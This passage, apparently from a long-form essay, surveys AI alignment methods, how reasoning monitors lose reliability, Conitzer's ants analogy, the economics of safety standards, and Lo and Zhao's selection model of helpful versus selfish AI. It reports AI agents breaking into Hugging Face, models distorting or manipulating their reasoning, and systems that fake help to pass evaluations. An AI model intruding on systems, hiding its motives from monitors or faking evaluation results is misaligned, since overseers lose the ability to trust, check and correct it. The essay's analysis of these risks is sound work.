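One approach to safety is to reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, usually by having another AI compare the model's actions with written principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. Carlsmith worries about this kind of failure. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation took part in the intrusion.

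The other way is to build on what a model learned in pretraining, for example by selecting a good character from the many it can imitate. Pachocki thinks this can fail when developers then train the model intensively on difficult objectives. The model may keep producing thoughts that sound aligned but distort them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

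Since neither method is dependable, developers need to check how a model's values carry over to new situations. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading what models write as they reason, and Pachocki says its evaluations show this becoming less reliable, for three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, improvements in pretraining have made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

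The last reason is a problem for the hope that imitation will keep AI legible. A better pretrained model matches human text more closely, but it can also do more of its work without writing anything down, so making a model more human-like in one way can make it less human-like in another.

Pachocki knows OpenAI's unreleased models far better than outside critics do, and his admission is not good publicity for the company. He does not think the problems are insurmountable, but he worries that alignment may not keep up with ability.

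### If humans worked for ants

Obedience would not solve every problem either. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer writes seven short fictional memoirs set in a world where ants have somehow made humans serve them. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI, and the ants for us. Conitzer assumes that alignment works as intended and asks whether the ants would be well served.

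| What the humans do | What happens to the ants | Comparable approach to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges | A disease kills colonies, and no human has studied disease | Limit AI to familiar tasks |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Humans farm anteaters and release them beside colonies | Maximise a reward |
| Study freely, but act only as before | Humans identify a deadly fungus and carry on as usual | Train on demonstrations |
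| Only give information | Humans cannot explain infection to ants | Let AI only answer questions |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways ants recognise | Humans turn back infected ants but may not use an antifungal | Allow only legible actions |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | Humans use other planets to protect ants, which never leave Earth | Protect a few fixed values |
| What ants would want if they understood | A council puts ants on spaceships near the speed of light | Infer people's preferences |

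If the humans are restricted to actions the ants can understand, they can't stop the fungus. With more freedom, they do things the ants could neither foresee nor judge. The anteater farms also count against Carlsmith's plan, at least for an AI as far beyond us as humans are beyond ants, because the ants could not have put such farms on a list of forbidden actions.

The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap between people and AI. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a less capable AI in mind, perhaps one that far surpasses people only at engineering, or one that imitates people well without much understanding. The researchers' methods may suit such systems. Mathematicians could still understand and simplify the AI proofs of 2026, so in mathematics, at least, the gap is not yet that wide. Conitzer doubts this will last, because he sees no reason to think that people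 can understand everything important.

He concludes that aligning a true superintelligence would involve some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are moral facts that an AI could discover for itself. Carlsmith thinks an AI's likeness to humans still matters in philosophy, and his next essay is about building AI that does "human-like philosophy". Someone has to decide how our concepts apply to possibilities we never considered, and an AI that extended them differently from us could follow every instruction and still produce a future we would reject.

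### What each alignment approach could still offer

Suppose training or cost pressure removes most of a model's internal similarity to people, but the model still behaves much like a person.

Alignment by imitation would seem to lose little, because it depends on behaviour. Developers could still use their knowledge of people to predict what the model will do. They might write down in advance how a conscientious employee would act in 200 new situations, and the model might do the same in 190. They could learn from the ten failures where the model differs from people. But the 190 successes would be weaker evidence than the same record from a human employee, because we have other reasons to expect a human to keep behaving like a human. Developers would need to repeat the test whenever they trained the model further or gave it a new kind of work.

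Reading a model's reasoning would lose much more of its value. If the model no longer works out its answers in words, its written reasoning is just another output. Readers could still judge it as an argument, by redoing a calculation or looking up a cited document, but they could not use it to learn the model's motives. For example, a model might write a sound case for a supplier that it chose for an unrelated reason. Pachocki hopes to combine the reading of reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. Such monitors would not require the model to think in words, but developers would presumably need known examples of misbehaviour to train and test them.

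Human feedback requires only an output that people can judge, so it would remain most useful where judging is easy. Carlsmith emphasizes refusal, which is often easier to judge than the quality of an AI's work. A rater may be unable to tell whether a ten-year business plan is wise, but can often tell from a log whether an agent entered a computer without permission. People could therefore keep training and testing an alien system on what it must not do, even after they can no longer evaluate its best work. They would still depend on the model to extend those judgements to cases that no rater saw, and alien motives make it hard to predict how it would do so.

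All three approaches would then rely more heavily on testing, which would use up part of what a developer saved by giving up likeness.

### Who would pay for likeness

Customers already pay for good behaviour where it makes a product more useful. They have less reason to pay for it in rare and dangerous situations, which most of them will never see and which largely harm other people.

The law could make developers bear those costs. In the earlier example, the company would have kept the legible design if a failure had cost it more than $140 million, so a court would need to make it pay just under half of the $300 million in damage. But a company with only $100 million to lose would still choose the cheaper design, unless the law also required it to carry insurance. No payment would be enough after a catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so for that risk the law would have to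 set conditions in advance.

An agreement between developers could also work, because competition can leave them all worse off. Suppose two companies each handle a billion tasks a year with the legible design, charge 12 cents a task, and earn $20 million. If one switches to the cheaper design and charges slightly less than 10 cents, it takes the whole market. With testing and expected losses still at $11 million, it earns about $29 million and its rival earns nothing. If both switch and charge 10 cents, each earns $9 million. Each company therefore earns more by switching, whatever the other does, but if both switch, they earn less than if neither had.

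A penalty of more than $9 million for any company that switched alone would remove the temptation, as long as someone could detect the switch. Competition authorities might object to a private agreement because customers would pay 12 cents instead of 10. A public rule would avoid that problem and also bind companies that refused to join.

Pachocki favours mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns until shared standards exist. He also gives the best argument against slowing down, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI built by others. An agreement that left out a major developer would make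 that argument stronger.

### When selection keeps alignment

Lo and Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, study what happens if nobody plans the outcome and AI systems spread or disappear according to how well they compete. They define alignment by what a system does for people, not by its motives or inner workings, so their model applies even to an AI that works nothing like a human mind.

In this model, systems that share weights or infrastructure form a family. In normal times, a system that helps people gives up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to make more copies. In each period, a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits the whole family with probability p. People then restore systems, favouring those that helped them.

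In the simplest case, people never misjudge a system and the AI cannot recover without them. If a family spends a share f of its activity on helping people, its long-run growth rate is

p × ln(f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − cf) + a constant

The rate is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. With shocks in 2% of periods and a 10% cost of helping, selection favours a family that helps people 20% of the time. Helping works like insurance, since a family that never helped would die out at the first shock.

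The full result subtracts two terms:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here s is the probability that people treat a system as it deserves, and a is the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. With the same 2% and 10%, if people judge correctly 95% of the time, the share falls from 20% to about 15%, and at about 85% it reaches zero. Even with perfect judgement, the share falls to zero once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

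Developers still have some time before AI reaches that kind of independence. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks its agents spent four to eight hours on needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI is trying to automate more of this work, and if it succeeds, its systems will depend less on people.

Rewards in normal times can promote alignment much more than rescue after a shock can. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours complete alignment if the reward for helping, multiplied by 2s − 1, is at least as large as the cost of helping, where s is the proportion of the time that judges are right. Less accurate judges therefore need to offer larger rewards. If the cost is 10%, perfect judges need to offer a reward of at least 10%, those who are right 90% of the time need to offer 12.5%, and those who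 are right 75% of the time need to offer 20%.

People may stop checking whether AI is aligned. If everyone benefits from aligned AI but only some people take on the burden of checking it, those who don't check do better, and in one model checking eventually disappears. Partial alignment may also not be enough. In one set of 1,000 simulations, people needed AI to help them at least 32% of the time to keep growing in number as AI spread. The AI could recover without people, and the human population reached safety within ten generations in only 52% of the runs.

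Punishing systems that fail evaluations favors genuine help only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. In one example, evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, and faking help reduces it by 15%. Systems that genuinely help do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of growth. If the penalty is smaller, selfish systems do best. If it is larger, fakers do best, because honest systems lose too much growth when evaluators wrongly punish them. Google accidentally penalized a model for talking about shortcuts, which had a similar effect within that single model.

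Alignment that depends on control can also fade once the control ends. In the model, one human generation spans 50 generations of AI. If helping people reduces a system's rate of reproduction by 5% per generation and nobody rewards the help, the ratio of fully aligned to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value over that time.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that systems in a family act independently, that helpful AI makes the human population grow and selfish AI makes it shrink, and, in most of the results, that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours. They say the quantities are hard to estimate and the thresholds are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the strategic choices of AI companies, which can change what they train much faster than a population evolves.

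Companies also complicate the model's central mechanism, because a developer will usually restore a profitable product after a failure, whether or not it was good for the public. Selection would then favour systems that help their owners. A regulator could bring selection closer to the model's mechanism by allowing a failed system back into use only after outside evaluators had examined its behaviour.
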